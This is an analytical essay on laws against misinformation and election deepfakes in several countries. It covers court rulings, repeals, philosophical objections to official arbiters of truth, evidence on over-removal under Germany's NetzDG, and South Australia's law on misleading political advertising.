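In September 2024, California passed two laws on election deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). One of them, AB 2839, let any recipient sue over altered media that would look authentic to a reasonable person and was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects or falsely undermine confidence in a result. Christopher Kohls had made a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". His lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute sued within minutes of the governor's signature, according to their page *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

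Judge John Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in responding. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the law failed because of the speech it targeted. It discriminated by viewpoint, because it penalised deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. It also went beyond defamation and fraud, since it didn't require anyone to have been harmed, and it allowed almost anyone to sue.

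Mendez also found the harm test too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might appeal to one voter and repel another, so nobody can tell in advance whether it harms the campaign. The state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video broke the law. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer, but Mendez said this would "kill the joke", and on many videos the disclaimer would have filled the screen.

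The order suggests narrower laws that might survive. California could restrict only demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote, or only lies that actually intimidate voters. Or it could let only injured candidates sue. Each change would replace a prediction about political effects with something a court can check.

Mendez also faulted the state for not showing that milder remedies would fail. The plaintiffs' expert had pointed to Community Notes, which are written by users on X, and Grok, the AI chatbot available there. The order describes both as crowdsourced, but Grok's answers come from a language model that one company trains and instructs. The American constitution's free-speech guarantee restrains governments, not companies, so the comparison works legally. In practice, though, the judge was offering a private AI arbiter as one substitute for a public law, without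 any finding on how often Grok is right.

AB 2655 required large platforms to block similar content. Mendez ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields platforms from liability, and California has appealed, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. That ruling has no bearing on whether a legislature may penalise falsehood, because it rests on a federal statute that Congress could amend. The injunction on AB 2839 is also limited, since it formally protects only the named plaintiffs from enforcement by state officials.

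### Measures that governments and parliaments abandoned

Malaysia's government passed its Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018, weeks before an election. The Act covered any news that was "wholly or partly false" and allowed up to six years in prison. The first person convicted was a Danish visitor who had claimed in a video that police took 50 minutes to reach the scene of a shooting. Police also investigated Mahathir Mohamad, the opposition leader, for alleging that somebody had sabotaged his plane. Mahathir won the election. His coalition's first attempt to repeal the Act failed in the upper house, where the old governing party still had a majority. Its second attempt succeeded in December 2019.

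After the Act's repeal, a later Malaysian government used emergency powers in March 2021 to make it an offence to spread fake news about COVID-19 or the emergency. The ordinance lasted until the end of the year.

The US Department of Homeland Security announced the Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022 as an internal group to coordinate the department's work on foreign and criminal disinformation. The board was not a law, and it had no power to order removals or punish anyone. The department explained this badly and late, and critics compared the board to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The department paused it after three weeks and closed it in August. The board never ruled on any statement, so its record is not evidence of how such a body would perform. The episode does suggest that an American government quickly loses public trust if it appears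 to be setting up an arbiter of truth, whatever the arbiter's actual powers.

Britain's government planned to make large platforms address some content that was lawful but harmful to adults. In July 2022 ministers published a provisional list, which included harmful and "demonstrably false" health advice, such as telling people to drink bleach to cure cancer. Platforms would have had to assess the risk and state in their terms how they treated such material, though they could have chosen to allow it. Opponents argued that large fines would lead platforms to remove too much. In November 2022 the government dropped the duties on content harmful to adults. Instead, it required large platforms to enforce their own published terms and give users tools to filter what they see.

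Parliament kept a much narrower rule on falsehood. Section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send a message one knows to be false, without reasonable excuse, intending to cause "non-trivial" psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. Recognised news publishers are exempt. The offence answers most of the objection Inforrm raised in 2019, because it gives moderators and police a legal standard for judging a deliberate lie.

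The intent requirement exempts people who believe what they repeat, so the law will miss many of the people who spread a rumour. During the riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024, a man received a three-month sentence for pretending in a livestream that rioters were chasing him. Police also arrested a woman who had shared a false name for the Southport attacker, but they dropped the case for lack of evidence. By then, the name had reached a very large audience.

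Brazil's Senate passed a "fake news" bill in 2020. By May 2023, when the lower house was ready to vote, the text had grown to cover platforms' duties on serious crimes as well as the mass spread of known falsehoods by automated accounts. Google linked its Brazilian home page to an article attacking the bill, and supporters postponed the vote because they lacked a majority. In 2024 the speaker announced that the house would start again with a new text.

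The Supreme Court then changed the law itself. Under a 2014 statute, platforms were generally liable for a user's post only if they disobeyed a court order to remove it. In June 2025 the court held by eight votes to three that this rule did too little to protect fundamental rights and democracy. A platform can now be liable for illegal content if it ignores a notice from a user, though defamation still requires a court order. For grave illegal content such as terrorism, child sexual abuse and attacks on democracy, it can be liable for a systemic failure to act. The ruling applies only to illegal content, so it doesn't cover false statements that break no law. Brazil's electoral court separately orders the removal of notoriously untrue claims that affect the integrity of an election.

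The ruling gave Brazil stricter platform liability without the legislature's approval. People who thought the bill gave platforms too much reason to delete content have the same objection to the ruling, and they cannot vote the judges out.

### Laws still in force

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) took effect in October 2019. The first directions, late that year, went to opposition politicians, an opposition party and a website critical of the government. Ministers replied that the statements were false, and pointed out that a correction direction normally leaves the original post up with a notice attached, so readers can compare the two versions. This is an advantage over deletion. But an opposition party has no equivalent order to request when it thinks a minister has misled the public.

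The courts check these directions and examine for themselves whether a statement is true. In 2021 the Court of Appeal, the country's highest court, upheld most of the ministers' directions in cases brought by the Singapore Democratic Party and The Online Citizen, but set aside part of one against the party. However, directions normally stay in force during an appeal, and Singapore had held a general election by the time of that ruling.

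Turkey's Article 217/A, in force since October 2022, punishes false statements with one to three years in prison. The offence is quite narrow on paper. The statement must concern national security, public order or public health and be capable of disturbing public peace, and the speaker must act solely to create anxiety, fear or panic. In December 2022 the journalist Sinan Aygül went to jail after posting a claim about alleged sexual abuse of a girl, which Aygül had quickly retracted with an apology. A court later sentenced Aygül to ten months. A journalist who withdraws a story seems unlikely to have been acting solely to cause panic. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court rejected the main opposition party's challenge to the offence.

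In 2009 South Korean prosecutors charged an economics blogger known as Minerva with spreading false information online to harm the public interest. A trial court acquitted him, and in 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down the offence because the term "public interest" was too vague. The Canadian majority's reasoning was similar.

The amendment that South Korea's parliament passed in December 2025 relies mainly on civil damages. Courts may award up to five times the proven loss if a distributor spread false or manipulated information for profit or to cause harm, according to JURIST's *South Korea enforces amended law on false and manipulated information* (2026). The Star's *South Korea strengthens law to curb spread of fake news* (2026) reports that these damages apply to publishers with more than 100,000 subscribers or average monthly views. Anyone who distributes information more than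 twice after a court has found it false faces a fine of up to 1 billion won, or about $656,000, according to Security Management's *South Korea Begins Enforcement of False Information Law*.

The damages require proven loss, which brings them close to defamation law, and the fine depends on an earlier court ruling, which gives fair warning. Reports differ, however, on whether the law requires intent. The Star describes it as covering intentional falsehood, while Yun (2026), reporting the regulator's announcement, includes negligence. If negligence is enough, a newsroom that made an honest but careless mistake could face punitive damages.

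The duties on platforms depend less on courts. They apply to services with more than a million users a day, according to Financial News' *Fake news could be removed starting today* (2026). The main duties, according to the law firm BKL, are to act on reports of false information, adopt a policy on it and publish transparency reports. The Asia Business Daily describes a duty to delete or block false information. Critics quoted in International IDEA's *Lawmakers approve controversial bill targeting fake news* (2025) say the law is too ambiguous about what counts as fake news and shifts that decision from courts to platforms and regulators.

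Journalists' groups expect the threat of repeated legal claims to deter reporting, even if publishers defeat them (Fortune, 2026). The US State Department told Korean media that the law undermines free expression and hurts American platforms (The Korea Times, 2026). The department was partly defending companies that would lose money under the law, but the journalists' worry is plausible, because legal fees can bankrupt a small outlet before any judge rules. The law has been in force for only five months, so there is little evidence of its effects yet.

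The European Union's Digital Services Act has no general ban on falsehood. Besides the duties on systemic risk, it requires platforms to give reasons for removing a post, handle complaints and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement if a user asks. The disinformation code began as a voluntary industry commitment in 2018 and has been a formal code of conduct under the Act since July 2025. Signatories promise measures such as cutting off advertising money for disinformation, acting against fake accounts and working with fact-checkers. Signing is still voluntary, and X left the code in 2023.

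The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading users with paid "verified" badges, keeping a poor public archive of its advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission could establish each of these breaches without deciding whether any post was true. It has also been investigating how X deals with information manipulation, and a penalty on that ground would be a much harder test of whether regulators can supervise systems without judging content.

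### Four ways to fail

People who say that misinformation laws fail may mean that legislators refused to pass them, courts struck them down, governments abused them, or the laws did not reduce misinformation. These claims need different evidence, and some conflict with each other.

The bills in Australia and Brazil did not pass, and Britain removed its proposed duties for adults before they could take effect. These failures are evidence about votes and public trust, but not about how the measures would have worked. The courts in Canada, India and California examined the texts and found much the same faults: an undefined harm, a standard that left speakers unsure what was allowed, and in India a government judging claims about itself. No court held that truth is unknowable. Even the Canadian majority, which stressed how hard it is to prove total falsity, focused mostly on the law's purpose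 and breadth.

Abuse means using a law against critics or for a purpose other than its stated one. The evidence of abuse is strongest for Turkey and nearly as clear for Malaysia, which investigated an opposition leader during an election campaign. Singapore's case is more disputed, because a direction against an opposition party may still correct a real error. Judging whether Singapore abuses its law would require knowing both how many directions go to the opposition and how often government supporters made equally serious false claims without receiving one.

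If a misinformation law counts as a failure either because it was defeated or because its government abused it while in force, then nearly every such law fails, and the claim that these laws fail is uninformative. A stronger criticism is that they tend either to lose in court or to be dangerous.

There is very little evidence on whether the laws reduce misinformation. A good study would measure how far false claims spread, or how many people believed them, before and after a law took effect, and compare the change with that in a similar country without such a law. Platforms hold most of the necessary data. The number of orders, fines or arrests is a poor substitute, since a government can increase all of them without changing what anybody believes. Britain's offence had been in force for six months when the Southport rumour spread. It did not prevent that episode, but it may have deterred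 other lies that nobody can now count.

### Narrow drafting or weak checks

Some misinformation laws may have survived because legislators drafted them narrowly, and some because the courts and opposition parties in those countries are too weak to remove them.

Where courts or legislatures can resist the government, measures with broad tests of falsity have mostly failed. Courts struck down Canada's offence, India's rule and AB 2839, and Australia's bill failed in parliament. The measures that lasted in such places either require deliberate deception, like Britain's offence, or avoid ruling on individual falsehoods, like the EU's Act. In 2021 an Ontario court struck down a ban on certain false statements about election candidates because Parliament had removed the word "knowingly", and Parliament then restored the requirement of knowledge.

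A narrowly drafted law can fail to cover misleading claims by powerful officials, as France's 2018 law did. In 2019, shortly before a European election, the interior minister exaggerated in a tweet, wrongly saying that protesters had attacked a hospital. Two politicians used the law to seek the tweet's removal. The Paris court refused, partly because nobody had shown that the tweet was spreading by artificial or automated means.

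Turkey is the best example of weak checks on a misinformation law. Its offence has more conditions than Canada's had, yet prosecutors have used it against journalists and the Constitutional Court has let it stand. Such conditions protect speakers only if someone independent enforces them. Singapore's broad law has also survived, in a country that one party has governed since 1959. Judges there sometimes rule against ministers, but they have to apply a statute that the governing party wrote.

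A country's general level of freedom predicts the fate of its misinformation law less well than one might expect. Freedom House, an American research group, rated India, Malaysia and Singapore all "partly free" in 2025, but a court struck down India's rule, Malaysia's Act was dropped after a change of government, and Singapore's law is still in force. The outcome seems to depend on whether some institution is able and willing to stop the government on this subject.

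Both explanations therefore matter. Narrow laws are more likely than broad ones to last where checks on the government are strong, but a government that faces weak checks can keep almost any law it wants, so a law's survival alone is not evidence that it is well made.

The fourteen measures above cannot give a failure rate for misinformation laws in general. They are few compared with the 151 national laws in Chesterman's count, and they are not a random sample but some of the best-known cases, usually because somebody fought over them. The sample leaves out laws that nobody challenged and bills that ministers never introduced because their lawyers expected to lose. The cases are also not independent, since three are American and judges and legislators read one another's work.

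Knowing that a law survived can also make it seem narrower. A fairer test would have people rate how narrow each law is without knowing its outcome. Even then, countries with strong courts also differ from the others in their newspapers, parties and constitutions, and a dozen cases are too few to separate the effect of courts from the effects of those differences.

Which laws count as in force also depends on the date of the table. Canada's offence had been in its Criminal Code since 1892, and a table from 1991 would have listed it as in force. South Korea's new law defines falsehood broadly, and the country has a free press to test it and a Constitutional Court that struck down an earlier offence. If the court upholds the new law, the pattern described here will look much weaker.

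## The view that no official body should rule on truth

Some critics of misinformation laws would object even to a narrow law applied by independent judges, because they think no official should have a general power to decide which claims in public debate are true. Some of them allow exceptions, which matter a good deal in hard cases.

### Mill's argument from fallibility

The classic argument comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (Mill, 1859). Mill thought it wrong to silence an opinion even if everyone except the speaker believed it was false. His main argument can be set out in four steps:

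1. Anyone who judges an opinion false may be mistaken.
2. People can reasonably rely on a fallible judgement only if others are free to challenge it and have failed to refute it.
3. An authority that suppresses an opinion takes away that freedom.
4. The authority therefore undermines its own grounds for thinking the opinion false, and should not suppress it for that reason.

Mill accepted that governments may act on fallible judgements, as they do when they raise taxes and fight wars, but he denied that they may therefore ban dangerous errors. He reasoned that acting on a belief leaves other people free to show that it is wrong, while banning the opposite belief does not. "Complete liberty of contradicting and disproving our opinion" was, in his view, what justified acting on it. On this argument, a health ministry may recommend a vaccine on the best evidence it has, but only if critics remain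 free to say that the evidence is poor. Twomey makes a modern version of the same point in warning that an expert consensus can shift.

Legislators often try to avoid the problem by penalising only harmful falsehoods. Mill anticipated this as well, writing that "the usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion". In the case of the Australian parent's vaccine post, for example, a test of harm led back to the question of truth. *On Liberty* adds that false opinions often contain part of the truth, and that people who never hear a true belief challenged come to hold it as a prejudice.

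The argument is weaker for simple facts that people need by a deadline. If a post gives the wrong date for an election, voters gain nothing from a long debate about it, and those who turn up a day late can't use the correction. Mill accepted, in a later chapter, that the state could punish someone for telling an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house that corn dealers starve the poor. His third step also applies better to bans than to correction notices like Singapore's, which normally leave the original claim up.

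### Why being right does not confer authority

A correction order still forces people to publish a statement they may believe is wrong. The American political philosopher David Estlund offers a reason to object to this even if the official is right. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, describes an "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring that people who know best are therefore entitled to rule. Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

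1. Some people know better than others what should be done.
2. Authority over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept.
3. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.
4. Expertise alone therefore gives nobody authority over others.

Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers, but he asks "what makes you boss?" of someone who claims authority on the basis of knowledge. He compares the expert to a doctor, whose permission to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than the doctor's skill.

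Bryan Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses a reply from the philosopher Jason Brennan, who favours giving more political power to informed citizens. Brennan says he only needs to claim that nobody should have to accept incompetent people as bosses, not that experts should be bosses. That may be an argument about who should vote, but it gives much less support to a regulator of truth, because a person who posts a rumour isn't exercising authority over anyone.

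Estlund was writing about political decisions rather than factual claims, so his argument has to be extended to cover misinformation. It applies most easily where each camp distrusts the other's experts, as with vaccines. The difficulty is deciding which points of view count as "reasonable". Estlund excludes some, such as the belief that one race should rule others, but doesn't give a complete list. If ignoring overwhelming evidence also disqualifies a point of view, people who insist that the 2020 election was stolen cannot veto an official finding that it wasn't.

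Estlund does not reject all official rulings either. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he says that there can be legitimate bosses and gives the example of a jury. A jailer should respect its verdict even when it is mistaken, because trials tend to reach the right answer by a procedure that reasonable people can accept. His argument therefore counts against a minister or expert panel that relies only on superior knowledge, but not necessarily against something more like a court.

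### Falsity and the limits of human rights law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most countries, allows states to restrict expression only to protect other people's rights and reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Preventing falsehood is not among these purposes. Irene Khan therefore concluded in *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression* (2021) that prohibiting false information "is not in itself a legitimate aim". She was writing as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council.

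A state can still restrict a false statement if a clear law allows it and the restriction is necessary for one of the listed purposes. Khan says there must be a close connection between the statement and the harm, and gives weight to how direct, severe and immediate the harm is. Fraser and Murphy applied this test to Australia's 2024 bill, which listed six categories of harm, and had doubts about the four that did not require the harm to be imminent.

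Khan would allow more legal restriction than Mill. She accepts that election law may forbid falsehoods about the integrity of a vote if the ban is narrow and temporary and leaves political debate alone. She also distinguishes long-standing laws on defamation and financial fraud from newer offences of spreading loosely defined "false news".

### United States v. Alvarez

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, the highest American award for bravery in battle. The Stolen Valor Act made this lie a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. In *United States v. Alvarez* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2012), six of the nine justices found the Act unconstitutional, but they disagreed about why.

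Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four of the justices. He began from the rule that the government may not punish speech for its content outside a few long-recognised categories, which had never included falsehood (opinions on FindLaw). Laws on fraud, defamation and perjury all require something besides a lie, such as an injured victim or a threat to the work of a court, whereas this Act targeted "falsity and nothing more". Kennedy saw no limit to the subjects on which legislators could punish lies if the court upheld the Act.

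Kennedy then asked whether the Act was necessary. The government had not shown that false claims like Alvarez's damaged the standing of military medals, or that counter-speech (answering false statements with true ones) would be inadequate. People had already taken Alvarez for a phony before the FBI investigated, and once the lie became public, they mocked him online and a fellow board member called for his resignation.

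Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, was more willing to let the state regulate lies about easily checked facts, but he objected to the Act's breadth. It covered boasts in a bar, and it would have let prosecutors charge a pacifist who falsely claimed to be a war hero but ignore similar lies by other people. He thought a law that required proof of specific harm might survive. The next year Congress passed a narrower version, which MTSU's *United States v. Alvarez* describes as covering only lies told to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

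Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, would have upheld the original Act, because whether somebody won a medal is a hard fact that the speaker knows. But on history, science and other matters of public concern, he considered it "perilous" to let the government act as "the arbiter of truth", even if the truth can be found. Breyer quoted this passage with approval, and Kennedy's reasoning was broader still.

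In the Reporters Committee's *Supreme Court rules Stolen Valor Act unconstitutional*, the media lawyer Robert Corn-Revere welcomed the judgment as a rejection of the idea "that the government can be the arbiter of truth". That is a fair summary for politically contested facts, on which all nine justices were wary, but too strong for simple lies about checkable facts, which five of the nine thought the state had more room to punish.

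### Governments as sources of falsehood

Two practical arguments don't depend on philosophy or on any one constitution. The first is that governments spread falsehoods too. Khan cites a Myanmar military team that called itself a source of "true news" and posted doctored photographs about the persecuted Rohingya minority. She also reports that state bodies in various countries gave false figures for COVID-19 infections and deaths. Officials who publish such material are unlikely to order corrections to it.

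The second is that powers pass to successors. The politicians who passed Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act lost power within weeks to Mahathir, whose government could have used it against them. Legislators who trust the current minister to judge truth fairly also have to trust whoever holds the post after the next election. Khan cites a count of at least 34 journalists in jail on "fake news" charges in 2020, up from one in 2012. The count does not show how many of their reports were accurate, but a rise that steep is hard to explain by a decline in journalists' honesty.

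Both arguments are stronger against ministers than against independent courts, which can rule against the government of the day.

### Evidence on over-removal

Research on how much over-removal such penalties cause has focused most on Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). The law required large platforms to delete "obviously unlawful content" within 24 hours (Heldt, 2019, *Reading between the lines and the numbers*). Systematic failures could bring fines of up to €50 million, and the EU's Digital Services Act largely superseded the law in 2024 (*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, 2026). NetzDG covered existing crimes such as incitement and defamation, not misinformation as such, so it offers only indirect evidence about laws on falsehood.

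The largest study of deleted content is *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), published by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free expression. Researchers collected comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to politicians and media outlets in Germany, France and Sweden. They checked every eight or ten minutes for two weeks in each country in mid-2023, and found that 43,497 of 1,276,731 comments disappeared. Legal experts then examined random samples of the deleted comments. The last column below is the product of the two columns before it.

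| Country and platform | Comments deleted | Deleted comments that were legal | Legal deletions as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% | 1.1% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% | 0.4% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% | 11.3% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% | 6.3% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% | 3.9% |

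The think tank suggests that the high German percentages could reflect over-removal under NetzDG. The YouTube figures fit that explanation, but on Facebook, legal comments disappeared from the German pages about half as often as from the French ones, although France's Constitutional Council had struck down a similar 24-hour rule in 2020. An earlier Danish study, which The Future of Free Speech also describes, found that 98.9% of the comments deleted from five media pages on Facebook were legal. That is the same share as on German YouTube, even though NetzDG doesn't apply in Denmark.

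A more basic problem is that the researchers could not tell whether a comment was deleted by the platform, the owner of the page or the person who wrote it. According to the study, Meta itself found roughly nine-tenths of the content it acted on, but that figure does not show how many of the missing comments Meta removed. The legal category also included spam and unintelligible messages. Spam does not explain most of the result, because more than 56% of the removed comments were general expressions of opinion, but some of those may have broken a page's own rules or been withdrawn by the people who wrote them. If illegal comments are rare to begin with, most deleted comments will be legal under almost any moderation policy.

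Platforms' own reports suggest that they did not simply delete whatever users complained about. In the first reports under NetzDG, platforms rejected most complaints, and Twitter acted on only about 11%, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. But the Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns for the removal of extremist material, noted that a platform could avoid liability under NetzDG by deleting posts under its own rules. Such deletions would not appear as NetzDG removals, so the figures could leave out some over-removal.

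There is also evidence of under-removal. YouTube blocked or deleted only 35% of the videos that the Counter Extremism Project reported as illegal in 2020, though the group chose the videos and judged their legality itself. The law may also have done some good. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) cites research by Jiménez-Durán and colleagues that associated NetzDG with fewer hateful posts and hate crimes.

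A better test would follow the same kinds of pages before and after such a law took effect, compare them with pages in a country without one, and record who deleted each comment. Without such a test, the incentive to over-remove is clear, but the amount of over-removal under NetzDG is unknown. A law against misinformation might produce more over-removal than NetzDG did, because moderators can look up what counts as incitement more easily than what counts as misinformation.

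### Courts, platforms and slow corrections

Courts already decide what is true in fraud and defamation cases, as the dissenters in *R. v. Zundel* emphasised. People who oppose official rulings on truth answer, as Kennedy and Breyer did, that those laws require a specific victim or proof of injury, or are limited in some other way. This is a good answer, but it concedes that officials may rule on truth in some cases, such as when a lie costs somebody money. The objection then has to be to penalties for falsity alone, or to a standing power over public debate.

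In *Alvarez*, Alito asked why the constitution should give more weight to a dollar given to a homeless man who pretends to be a decorated veteran than to damage to the whole system of military honours. In practice, though, a court can check whether a particular person lost money or reputation. Harm to public confidence or to an election may be much larger, but it is far harder to trace to one statement.

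If the state refuses to rule on what is true, platforms will decide instead, and their record is poor. Khan, who criticises their vague definitions and limited appeals, wants the state to require transparency, fair procedures and independent oversight without regulating the content of posts. Defenders of the view can add that misinformation laws, like Australia's bill, often leave the decision with platforms anyway. A platform also can't imprison anyone, and a user it bans can post elsewhere, although someone whose audience is all on one service would lose that audience.

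Counter-speech is the weakest part of the case. Alvarez told a lie that was easy to check, in a community that quickly saw through it. But the false name for the Southport attacker spread too fast for corrections to catch up. In ReliefWeb's *Reverse the decline of freedom of expression*, Khan herself later warned of "a media sector too weak to debunk the lies" told during elections. Even Justice Louis Brandeis, whose 1927 opinion Kennedy cited in support of counter-speech, recommended more speech only if there was time for discussion to expose the falsehood.

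The usual reply is that the law is slow too. A criminal trial takes place months after a rumour has done its damage. Only an order issued within hours or days could stop the rumour, and such orders leave the least time to hear evidence. France's procedure gives a judge 48 hours, which is enough for a manifest falsehood but not for a disputed one. The reply holds for contested claims, but it fails for a false polling date on the eve of a vote, because the correct date is already public and a quick order could be both accurate and useful. Khan's exception for narrow election rules is therefore more convincing than an absolute ban on official rulings.

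### What the view asks of AI

On this view, a law should not require an AI model to repeat the government's position on a contested fact, or penalise the developer because the model contradicted it. Officials could still publish their data and argue their case, and ordinary laws on fraud and defamation would still apply. State-imposed duties of impartiality are also suspect. Khan warned about a Polish proposal under which a body largely controlled by the government would have decided which posts platforms had to restore.

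This view also supports having many competing models. If one developer's model gives a wrong account of an election, users may notice when a rival's model answers differently. This applies Mill's second step to AI, and it works only if the models can give different answers. Models trained on much the same writing may share the same errors, so having many brands does not guarantee real competition.

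Finally, users should be free to choose. Khan recommends that platforms select content from diverse viewpoints by default and let users change the settings. An AI model could set out the main positions on a disputed question unless the user asks for something else. But a user may prefer a model that always agrees with them, and in a free market they could choose one. Mill's argument depends on people meeting opposing views: "There is always hope when people are forced to listen to both sides," he wrote. Someone who holds this view has to accept that some users will choose badly, because preventing it would mean letting somebody else choose for them.

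## The view that law should act against harmful falsehood

Supporters of misinformation laws point out that platforms already decide which claims are false, in private and often without appeal. Without a law, the companies keep that power and rarely have to account for how they use it. A law could at least make them publish their rules, explain their decisions and hear appeals.

The *Chair's Foreword* to an Australian Senate committee's report on the 2024 bill argued that the voluntary code had fallen short and that platforms had no incentive to act early. According to Daniel Angus, a digital media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, the bill would have required platforms to publish an assessment of how easily misinformation could spread on their services, along with their misinformation policies and a media literacy plan. A regulator could check compliance without ruling on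 any post, as the European Commission did when it fined X. Rules against networks of fake accounts can also be enforced without ruling on posts, because investigators can identify these networks from how the accounts behave.

Angus welcomed the gain in accountability but regretted that the bill did not guarantee researchers access to the platforms' data. He also saw no use in separating misinformation from disinformation. Intent is very hard to prove once people start resharing a post, and the result is usually the same either way.

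This is a good argument for transparency, but a parliament could require transparency without defining misinformation, much as Khan proposed. To justify a law about falsehood, its defenders also need cases where the evidence is clear enough for the state to act on.

Supporters of laws against harmful falsehood find precedents in commerce, where most countries have long banned misleading claims about products. In *Submission to the Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election*, the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng (2025) reports an interview with Chris Sumner, who introduced South Australia's law on political advertising when he was the state's attorney-general. Sumner said people used to ask him why used-car sellers had to be honest when politicians did not.

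### South Australia's law on political advertising

Since 1985, South Australia has made it an offence to publish an electoral advertisement containing a purported statement of fact that is "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent". The maximum fine is A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for an organisation, according to ECSA, the state's electoral commission.

ECSA's *Chapter 6*, from the commission's report on the 2022 state election, explains how narrow the test is. The advertisement must aim to affect the result of an election. Opinions and predictions don't count as statements of fact. In 2010, a court treated Labor leaflets calling a candidate "soft on crime" as opinion because they quoted the speeches they based the label on. A statement must also be inaccurate and misleading, so the law allows harmless slips and accurate claims that leave a false impression.

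Todd Farrell (2026), in *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn’t everyone else?*, describes a typical complaint. During the 2022 campaign, a Labor advertisement said that ambulance ramping, the time ambulances spend queuing outside full hospitals, was "worse than ever". The claim was wrong, because ramping had fallen from 2,868 hours in October 2021 to 1,522 hours in February 2022. The electoral commissioner told Labor to withdraw the advertisement and publish a retraction.

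The commissioner decides such complaints on the balance of probabilities, after asking the advertiser to respond, and can then request a withdrawal or retraction. Only the Supreme Court can enforce the request, and only if it is satisfied beyond reasonable doubt. Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns for these laws, stresses this separation of powers in The New Daily's *Voters want truth in political advertising. Will our politicians listen?* (2026). An advertiser that disagrees with the commissioner doesn't need a separate appeal because it can refuse the request and make the commissioner prove the case in court. Ng found one party that had done so, on the advice of a senior barrister.

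In 2022 ECSA received 117 allegations of misleading advertising, up from 38 in 2018. It found no breach in 83 cases and lacked the evidence to assess another ten. The other 24, about a fifth, led to nine requests for retractions, 11 requests to stop publication, two other remedies and two warnings. It referred nobody for prosecution.

ECSA's weak point is speed. It aims to resolve most complaints within five business days, but in 2022 it usually missed that target. Complainants often sent too little evidence, and some advertisers argued over the wording of a retraction for days. Mick Sherry, the commissioner, said in InDaily's *‘Stress, anxiety’: SA electoral staff worn out running three polls* (2022) that his office had too few people for the work, though he still thought it should keep the job.

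He planned to double the staff handling complaints for the March 2026 election, according to Farrell, who had seen no reports of any objection or retraction by the day before the vote. Maddison (2026), in *Review to examine 'deeply worrying' election failures*, describes other problems with that election: long queues, short-staffed polling places and lost ballot boxes. The terms of reference in the South Australian Attorney-General's Department's *2026 state and voice election review* also cover the timeliness and consistency of decisions on misleading advertising. The review was still in progress at the end of November.

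### What evaluations found

The fullest evaluation is Ng's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with 34 people, including five former premiers, five electoral commissioners and eight party directors or secretaries. Parties in South Australia now check their advertisements with lawyers, and Labor's head office wants a file of evidence before it approves a claim. The embarrassment of a ruling matters more to parties than the fines. One party said it had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars pulping leaflets because of a single word or sentence. Jay Weatherill, a former Labor premier, said a party can lose a day of a four-week campaign to an adverse ruling.

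The South Australian interviewees all said that the law had not discouraged legitimate speech or damaged the commission's reputation for impartiality. But they also said that more recently, in 2018 and 2022, the parties had filed batches of complaints to keep their opponents busy and then publicised the rulings they won.

Most of these witnesses had helped to make, run or campaign under the law, and the law is least likely to silence parties with lawyers. The sample probably would not include a small community group that abandoned a leaflet because it feared a complaint. The study also did not compare the accuracy of advertisements in South Australia with that of advertisements elsewhere, so the evidence that campaigning improved comes from the impressions of people in politics.

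There is some independent evidence that ECSA is impartial. In a survey it commissioned after the 2022 election, 85% of voters agreed that it had acted impartially, up from 79% in 2018, and only about 4% disagreed. The question was about the whole election, not advertising, but trust in the commission had risen even though advertising complaints had tripled. ECSA has also ruled against both sides. SBS's *SA parties chided for 'misleading' claims* reports that Sherry found against a Liberal leader's claim about energy bill savings and a Labor senator's claim about a secret plan to cut the state's tax revenue.

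The Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which contains Canberra, adopted a similar law that first applied at its 2024 election. The ACT Legislative Assembly's *Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election and Electoral Act* (2026) records that the commission upheld one of 32 complaints. That complaint concerned a Labor advertisement that exaggerated a Liberal politician's views on abortion, presenting them as support for a total ban. Ng heard in the ACT about a complaint that was lodged three and a half weeks before the election and decided only a day or two before it. The president of the Canberra Liberals objected that one misleading advertisement had run on television during a football grand final, while the retraction appeared on social media.

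### Why a narrow rule can last

South Australia's law against misleading electoral advertising has lasted for four decades. The federal parliament banned "untrue" electoral advertising in 1983 but repealed the ban in 1984, after a committee criticised it. South Australia's drafters learned from this and limited their law to statements of fact that are materially misleading.

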